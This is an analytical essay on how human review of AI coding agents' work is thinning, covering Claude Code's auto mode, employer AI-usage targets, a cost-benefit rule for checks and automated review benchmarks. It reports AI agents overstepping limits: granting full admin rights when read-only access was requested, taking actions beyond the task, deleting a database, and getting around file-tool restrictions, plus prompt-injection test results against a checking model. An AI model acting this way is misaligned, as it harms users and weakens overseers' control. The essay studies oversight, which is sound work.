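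Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the AI agents' pull requests that GitHub projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. Many projects seem to have started out lax and then applied their usual rules, the reverse of what happened at NASA.

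A recorded review may still be careless. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less as they gained experience, so reviews could be getting both more common and shallower. Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Independent review looks more common for agents' work than for human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author.

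### Vendors and default settings

People often keep a default setting because changing it takes effort or because they assume the maker chose it for a good reason. The default also determines who has to justify their choice. Before August 14, 2026, developers had to change a setting to let Claude Code work without asking permission, and they might have had to explain that to their manager. Since then, new sessions on most individual and small-team plans have started in auto mode, where a separate model checks the agent's actions. A developer who wants to approve each action now has to change the setting, and may have to explain why they work more slowly than their colleagues.

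Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional for its larger customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, though Anthropic would ask some of them whether they wanted to switch. In October, the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and would email the administrators of large organisations before changing their default.

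Auto mode replaces the user's checks with a model's, so its effect depends on what the user did before. A developer who used to bypass every check gains some protection, but one who used to read every command carefully may be swapping a good check for one that sometimes misses things. According to Anthropic, its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing checks, and the model has since blocked something in about 10% of their sessions. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

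The announcement could also change what developers consider careful. According to it, auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested. The company compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, not with an engineer who knows the system and reads every command, but a busy reader could easily conclude that reading commands is pointless.

Another claim is that none of 720 prompt injection attempts by the testing company Trajectory Labs succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Repeating a scenario provides less information than trying a new one, and even with no successes in 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could plausibly succeed. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models. Most of the protection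 in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test shows little about how much auto mode adds.

Anthropic also names customers who already use auto mode, including Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 of its employees. These examples are marketing that relies on social proof. They show that respectable companies have accepted the setting, but not how many harmful actions got through at those companies. One example is a team at Adobe that runs agents in auto mode and then has its engineers review the finished pull requests. A company that copied only the setting would lack that review.

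Rehberger writes that vendors "are normalizing trusting LLM output". Auto mode partly fits this description, since it relies on one model to judge another. But Anthropic measured how often the checking model fails and published the results, which most teams haven't done for their own engineers. The company's article came out a week before the change took effect, so it couldn't show whether developers would give agents riskier work once the prompts were gone.

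The same article reports that teams and large organisations using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Early adopters may already have been keener on AI, but if the increase is real, their reviewers have about a quarter more changes to examine.

### Employers that measure AI use

Some employers now judge staff partly on how they use AI. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that AI use influences promotions and bonuses at Meta in 2026, and that managers assess how well employees use it to work faster and improve results. Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, had written that the company wanted to recognise those "helping us get there faster". Meta also has dashboards that track how widely its teams use AI tools.

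Merz (2026) writes in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* that during Merz's last few months at Meta, generating at least 90% of one's code with AI was "the minimum for a decent rating". Merz was laid off in May and now generates all code with AI at another large company, because "that's the expectation today". Merz suspects that adopting AI more slowly than some colleagues was one reason for the layoff, so the account isn't neutral, and other teams at Meta may have had different minimums.

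Layoffs can add to the pressure such measures put on employees. Huxiu reports that after Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had used data on their AI activity in deciding whom to dismiss. Employees who believe the allegation have a strong reason to keep their recorded AI use high, whatever the court decides.

Smaller companies have similar policies. *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that the marketing software company Conductor rates its 250 employees on AI from "role model" to "does not demonstrate". The scale covers how effectively they use AI and how much they champion it, so an engineer who keeps pointing out the tool's mistakes might worry about being rated low on championing it.

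None of these policies requires anyone to skip a review, and an engineer could generate every line with AI and still read all of it. A usage target's effect on checking depends on what people have to do to meet it, and the best evidence on that comes from outside software. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped close to 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

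The company later lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't yet. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries barely changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

Pointless queries waste time and money, but nobody has to rely on the answers. A minimum share of AI-written code, like the one Merz describes, is harder to meet without harm because the code ends up in the product. An engineer who keeps rejecting an agent's work must either keep asking for new versions or accept code she would rather have written herself, and with a deadline close, she may well accept it. This account of how such a rule works is a guess, since Gong and colleagues did not study code or measure checking.

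### More code for the same reviewers

Even without a usage target, AI can make reviews shallower by producing more code than reviewers have time to read. To study how this might happen, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 public articles and Reddit threads, filtered out those that weren't about code review, and analysed a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. LLMs labelled the claims in each document, then the researchers connected the claims by hand into a theory of 26 factors with 67 links between them.

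Most importantly, if agents help each developer write more code and the team still wants a person to review everything, reviewers have more to get through. Unless they also get more time, they look less closely. One practitioner says that engineers who review 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint are "skimming, not reading". A sprint usually lasts two weeks, or ten working days, so that is 20 pull requests a day. An engineer who spent four hours a day only on these reviews would have 12 minutes for each.

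A heavy review load also tires people, and tired reviewers care less about doing the job well. Giving them more hours for review makes the load more manageable but can tire them further, because many developers find reviewing AI code more draining than writing their own. It also leaves them less time to write code, which is how they learned to spot mistakes.

Skimming one change can make the next change to the same part of the program harder to judge, because the reviewer hasn't learned how that part works. Agarwal and colleagues call this growing gap in understanding "comprehension debt". A team that skims reviews during a busy month may therefore be worse at reviewing when it has time again. Merz describes the same sequence from experience, with pull requests arriving faster, reviewers skimming them, and fewer developers understanding the code.

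Despite its title, the study did not poll 3,100 people. Its sources include Reddit threads, which can each contain many opinions, and articles, several of which may repeat the same one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these sources over-represent early adopters and include advocacy by vendors, and that LLMs may have written some of the material. They present their theory as a proposal for others to test. Its first steps are hard to dispute for a team whose reviewing hours stay fixed, but the study doesn't measure how many teams keep them fixed.

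In their GitHub data, projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even allowing for the number of lines changed. Reviewers might be skimming, or the agents might be getting simpler jobs.

### Who gains from speed and who pays for failure

An executive can benefit from faster releases without suffering much when one goes wrong. Suppose that dropping second reviews saves a company $300,000 a year in engineers' time but adds a 10% chance each year of a failure costing $10 million. On average, the company loses $700,000 a year by dropping them. But in nine years out of ten that failure doesn't happen, and an executive whose bonus depends on delivery speed looks like a good manager. When it does happen, the engineers on call repair the damage overnight, customers go without the service, and the executive may have already moved to another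 company.

The executive doesn't have to be cynical for this to happen, because the savings appear in every quarterly report and the added risk doesn't appear until something breaks. NASA had a similar problem before the Challenger accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts one manager's view that "we were just eroding rubber O-rings", which cost little to replace. He could see that small expense, but the erosion had not yet destroyed a shuttle.

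Companies react much faster to overspending than to careless review, because overspending shows up on a bill. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no limits on its employees' use. A company notices a bill like that within weeks. If its reviewers skim the work for a month, it may not find out for a year, and may never connect the eventual failure with the skimming.

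Among colleagues, too, the person who sends AI-generated work can look productive while someone else has to find its errors. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained that some workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create extra work for the colleagues who have to review them. A company rewards the people who send such work if it counts how much AI each employee uses but not how much reviewing they cause.

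This explanation doesn't cover every case. People can take bad risks with their own property, as Alexey Grigorev did with his course platform. Executives can also lose their jobs after a public failure, which gives them some reason to insist on checks, particularly for the systems their customers see. The split between the people who benefit from less checking and the people who deal with the failures probably matters most when failures are small and frequent, taking up engineers' time but never reaching the news.

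### Companies that changed their rules

Several employers have since backed away from measuring AI use. Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews, but its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said about a year later that the company had dropped this, according to Munis's *‘I’m not going to force you’* (2026). Goldman Sachs's technology chief doesn't find it useful to track each person's AI use and instead watches how fast his 12,000 engineers get from an idea to production, according to Fortune's *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (2026). That avoids rewarding pointless queries, but engineers can also get to production faster by skipping reviews, so employers who measure speed need to measure failures too.

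Amazon changed its guidance for software engineers in October 2026. In a memo that Osmonbekov describes, the senior engineer Terk Terkowitz calls counting tokens and lines of code a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity. He advises engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work to document why and tell their manager, because that is "a finding, not a failing". This could make it easier to reject an agent's output. But Amazon is keeping the usage figures, which Terkowitz says still correlate well with the results that matter. He also encourages managers to look at why their lightest users do so little with AI, so engineers in the bottom tenth for usage might not feel much safer.

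These changes mostly ease the pressure to use AI, but they don't require anyone to check its work. Amazon added such a requirement after the Cost Explorer interruption, when it made peer review mandatory for production access. Some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues want similar rules, such as requiring a lead engineer to review any change that affects security. Others would stop accepting "the AI did it" as an excuse, because they think authors take more care when they know they will have to answer for the code.

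## When is less checking reasonable, and what must replace it?

Requiring a person to review every change is worth the time only if the reviews catch enough errors. If they don't, an engineer who checks less may be making a sensible decision, even if it looks careless to others.

### The case for checking less

AI tools have improved so fast that a checking standard from early 2025 may now be stricter than necessary. Charity Majors, co-founder of the software-monitoring vendor Honeycomb, writes in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026) that for most of 2025 it was reasonable to regard AI code as slop. In her view, that changed in November 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and AI has since written code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns. Reading that code closely takes as long as before but catches fewer mistakes.

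Engineers also have limited attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving each request defeats the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An engineer who spends an hour checking an agent's spelling corrections has less time to check its changes to the payment system, so reading everything with equal care could make the most important code less safe.

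Many mistakes are also easy to undo. Most teams keep their code in Git, which records earlier versions, so a developer can usually reverse an agent's bad edit in seconds. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Some interviewees also paid less attention in such environments, which makes sense if a mistake there can't do much harm.

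### When a check is worth making

These arguments fit the rule that a check is worth making when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost, or p × d × L > c. Here p is the chance of a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI agent is about to run a script on a company's live database, and one in 1,000 such scripts would do $50,000 of damage. Running a script unchecked then costs $50 on average. An engineer who earns $100 an hour needs six minutes to work out what the script does, so each check costs $10.

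| Chance of catching a harmful script | Average loss prevented | Cost of the check | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $30.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 20% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| 13.6% | $6.80 | $10.00 | −$3.20 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. A tired engineer who blocks the same share spends $10 to prevent an average loss of $6.80. If her only choice is whether to make this check, she is right to skip it.

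Her employer could improve the check instead. If a clearer display of what the script will delete raised her detection rate to 60%, the same six minutes would prevent $30 of losses. The company therefore gives up $20 per script when she drops the check. She usually can't redesign the prompt herself, so a decision that is sensible for her can leave the company with much less protection than it could have had for the same money.

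Most permission prompts take far less than six minutes to read. A ten-second look costs about 28 cents at the same wage, and for this script it would be worth it even with a 13.6% chance of catching the problem. But most commands are much safer than this script. If only one command in 100,000 would do $50,000 of damage, a look with the same chance of catching it prevents an average loss of about 7 cents, so skipping the look is reasonable too.

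The rule counts only the errors that a check catches. It leaves out comprehension debt, so a team that drops every check that fails the rule may get worse at the checks it keeps.

### Why the loss is hard to judge

Engineers get daily evidence of how much effort a check takes and how often an agent makes mistakes. A company can also plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. The loss from a missed error is harder to estimate because the person making the estimate may never have experienced the most damaging failure.

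Suppose 999 of every 1,000 mistakes an agent makes cost $100 each to fix, and the other one destroys data worth $5 million. The average mistake then costs about $5,100. An engineer who has dealt with 200 of these mistakes has an 82% chance of never having seen the expensive one, and in that case would sensibly but wrongly put the average loss at $100. If one action in 100 contains a mistake, a $1 check on each action that catches half the mistakes would seem to prevent an average loss of 50 cents per action, when it actually prevents $25.50.

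General engineering experience only partly helps people estimate the loss an agent could cause, because that depends on what the agent can reach and whether the company's backups work. Alexey Grigorev didn't know that deleting his database would also delete its automatic backups, so he would have underestimated the loss however well he understood the agent.

The rule also works less well for losses that a company couldn't survive. A large company can treat a rare $50,000 loss as an ordinary cost because it can expect the gains from many successes to make up for it. A start-up that loses its only copy of its customers' data may go out of business. It should pay more than the average loss to avoid that, just as people buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout. Even perfect backups can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leak of medical records.

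Practitioners seem to take the loss into account to some extent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one administrator rights. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey more often gave agents a high degree of autonomy for testing (53%) than for security and compliance work (39%).

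Other answers in Wu and colleagues' survey are harder to explain as sensible adjustment. Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had stronger checks later in the process, but this seems to be the opposite of following the rule.

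Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If people set autonomy mainly according to what could go wrong, the kind of work would probably matter more. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and the work categories are broad. A developer might distinguish carefully between a harmless test and one that touches customer data, but both would count as testing in the survey.

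### More discipline, but in different places

Majors accepts much of the case for reading less code, but she concludes that teams using AI need more engineering discipline. Writing code used to be slow and expensive, so teams kept it for years, and much of what they knew about their product was recorded only in the code. She argues that now that AI can produce code almost for free, teams could treat it as disposable, provided they record elsewhere what the software has to do.

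She borrows a test from the programmer Chad Fowler, which is to imagine deleting a system's entire implementation. Fowler thinks teams find this frightening because they don't know exactly which behaviour they need to keep or how to tell whether a new version is correct. A reviewer who reads each new line carefully may still not know these things.

Majors also thinks people are bad at validation, because they overlook small details and get used to repetition. She would rather rely on tests that record how the software actually behaves, replays of real users' traffic against new versions, and detailed monitoring of the live system. She models this approach on how companies came to manage servers. Administrators used to repair each server by hand, but many companies now replace faulty ones automatically. Honeycomb shuts down the oldest machine in one of its clusters every Tuesday, which tests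 whether the replacement process still works.

Majors is arguing for replacing line-by-line review with something better, and she denies that she is telling people to ship unread code now. She says the tools for working this way don't exist yet, and she guesses that fewer than 10% of teams have the short, fast feedback loops she considers the main sign of discipline. If she is right, most teams that stop reading their code today lose a check without replacing it.

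Monitoring finds a failure only after it has started. That is often good enough for a slow web page, which engineers can fix by restoring yesterday's version, but it helps much less with a deleted database or a leaked password. Majors's company, Honeycomb, sells monitoring tools and benefits if engineers shift their effort to monitoring, though she may still be right about how badly people check code.

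Survey evidence from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, fits her view that results depend on the system around the AI. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier and concludes that the greatest returns come from improving internal platforms, workflows and team alignment. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises another finding, that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. DORA collected its answers in June and July 2025, before the models that changed Majors's mind. The survey also can't show that better engineering systems caused the better results, because well-run companies may have both.

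### What automated checking can add

If people check less, software can do some of the checking. The most direct evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). But the comparison is hard to interpret because of how Anthropic selected the sessions.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The harm scale ran from 0, for fully reversible harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible, company-wide harm. The two percentages are the shares of sessions that scored 7 or more. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

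Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but users need to know the share of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode is worse if the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If they flag its sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode is even safer than it looks. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

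Session length, like users' choice of mode, could bias the comparison. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A tired person could easily approve that, because they had asked Claude to set up access. But Anthropic chose which successes to publish, so these examples don't show how often the check fails.

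Automated code review has been tested more thoroughly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. In half of the changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it afterwards. They asked AI agents to review each change without telling them that it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

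The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. An agent using Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Each review by the best agent cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together caught 82.1%. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, the 50% doesn't measure how good those reviewers are. The more informative result is that the best agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

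The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it does not penalize agents for false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. The best agent made about six comments per review, so finding a bug is useful only if the person reading the comments acts on the right one. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which reviews written by an LLM helped expert developers find more minor problems, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save them time.

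Agents did worse on large changes. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can skip human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on consequential ones.

If we take the benchmark's detection rates at face value, the decision rule similarly implies that a good automated check justifies less human review of ordinary changes, but not of the most dangerous ones. Suppose again that a change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. An automated review that catches 71.9% of such errors costs $3 and prevents an average loss of about $36. Adding a human reviewer for $10 raises the share caught to 82.1%, but prevents only about another $5 in losses, so it isn't worth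 the cost. If the possible loss is $500,000, adding the human prevents about another $51, which easily justifies the $10.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some remedies try to make human checks better or easier, while others limit the damage an unchecked mistake can cause, so they still work when nobody is paying attention. Few of these remedies have been properly tested.

| Remedy | Main effect | Best evidence so far |
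|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Lowers the cost of checking | An experiment in which it didn't improve protection |
| Clearer prompts | Catches more errors | Incident reports and a survey |
| Approval matched to risk | Saves attention for costly errors | A research design and developers' preferences |
| Reversible actions | Reduces the loss | Individual incidents |
| Restricted access | Prevents some errors and reduces the loss | Incident reports and surveys |
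| Reviewer rotation | May catch more errors | Indirect evidence only |
| Senior sign-off | May catch more errors, at a higher cost | Indirect evidence only |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the experiment on fewer prompts, which simulated a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. None of the participants worked in software.

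| How permissions worked | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model asked only about some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user wrote standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In this experiment, the model let through eight actions, all harmless, and sent all seven overreaching ones to the user for approval. Users still approved nearly half of those seven, so removing the unnecessary prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful with the rest.

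People who wrote standing rules did worst. They left most decisions for later, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who had to decide on every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't show why they did worse. The researcher also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

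Not all of this overreach was dangerous. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, so the experiment couldn't test the main reason to want fewer prompts, which is to stop people from becoming habituated to them over months.

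Everyone in the experiment saw a plain-language description of each action, so clear prompts don't guarantee good decisions. Clear prompts may help more with shell commands, which are harder to read. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and concluded that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at which lines had changed were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, though those developers may simply be more careful. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions, and leave this for others to test.

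Matching approval to risk follows from the decision rule, since a check is worth more when the possible loss is larger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identifies a research design that screens actions by risk as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security. None of the commercial products it surveyed had adopted this design.

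Amazon has tried something similar for its own engineers. According to NDTV, citing Business Insider, the company introduced a 90-day "reset" after a run of incidents. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, told staff it would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the systems that can directly affect customers. This leaves engineers free to move quickly elsewhere. But this works only if the company knows which systems are dangerous, and a mistake in an apparently minor system can spread to an important one.

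Making actions reversible changes the calculation more than any improvement in reviewing could. If the company in the worked example can undo a bad script for $500, an unchecked script costs it 50 cents on average, so even a perfect check isn't worth $10 and less checking is clearly reasonable. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 19% of the answers mentioned reversibility, such as checkpoints or rollbacks, and 34% mentioned limits on what agents could do.

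No experiment has measured how much damage backups or access limits prevent, but an agent can't delete a database that its login can't reach, however carelessly somebody approves its commands. The incidents suggest how both safeguards can fail. Grigorev had backups but had never fully tested them, and some agents got around limits that covered only their built-in file tools. So a team that relies on either safeguard to check less should first restore a backup and try to get around its own restrictions. Only 53% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they restricted their agents' access at all.

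Nobody seems to have tested reviewer rotation on AI-written code. Reviewers approve more of agents' code as they gain experience, so a fresh reviewer might look more closely. But that reviewer would also know less about the project, and the gain could be small. If rotation raised detection from 5% (the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session) to 17% (their rate early in a session), a check in the worked example would prevent an average of $8.50 in losses instead of $2.50, which is still less than the $10 it costs.

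Senior sign-off is the remedy news reports have most often linked with Amazon. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Treadwell planned to require it for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies introducing such a rule, so we can't judge from its experience whether sign-off works.

Experienced people seem to recognise more errors, which favours having them sign off on scripts. But their time costs more, and a few senior engineers who have to approve everyone's changes will soon have a queue. Suppose a senior engineer spends six minutes checking each script, at a cost of $20. If she catches 60% of harmful scripts, she prevents an average loss of $30 per script checked, which justifies the cost. If the queue makes her skim and she catches only 30%, she prevents $15, and the company would do better to have her check only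 the scripts that could do the most damage.
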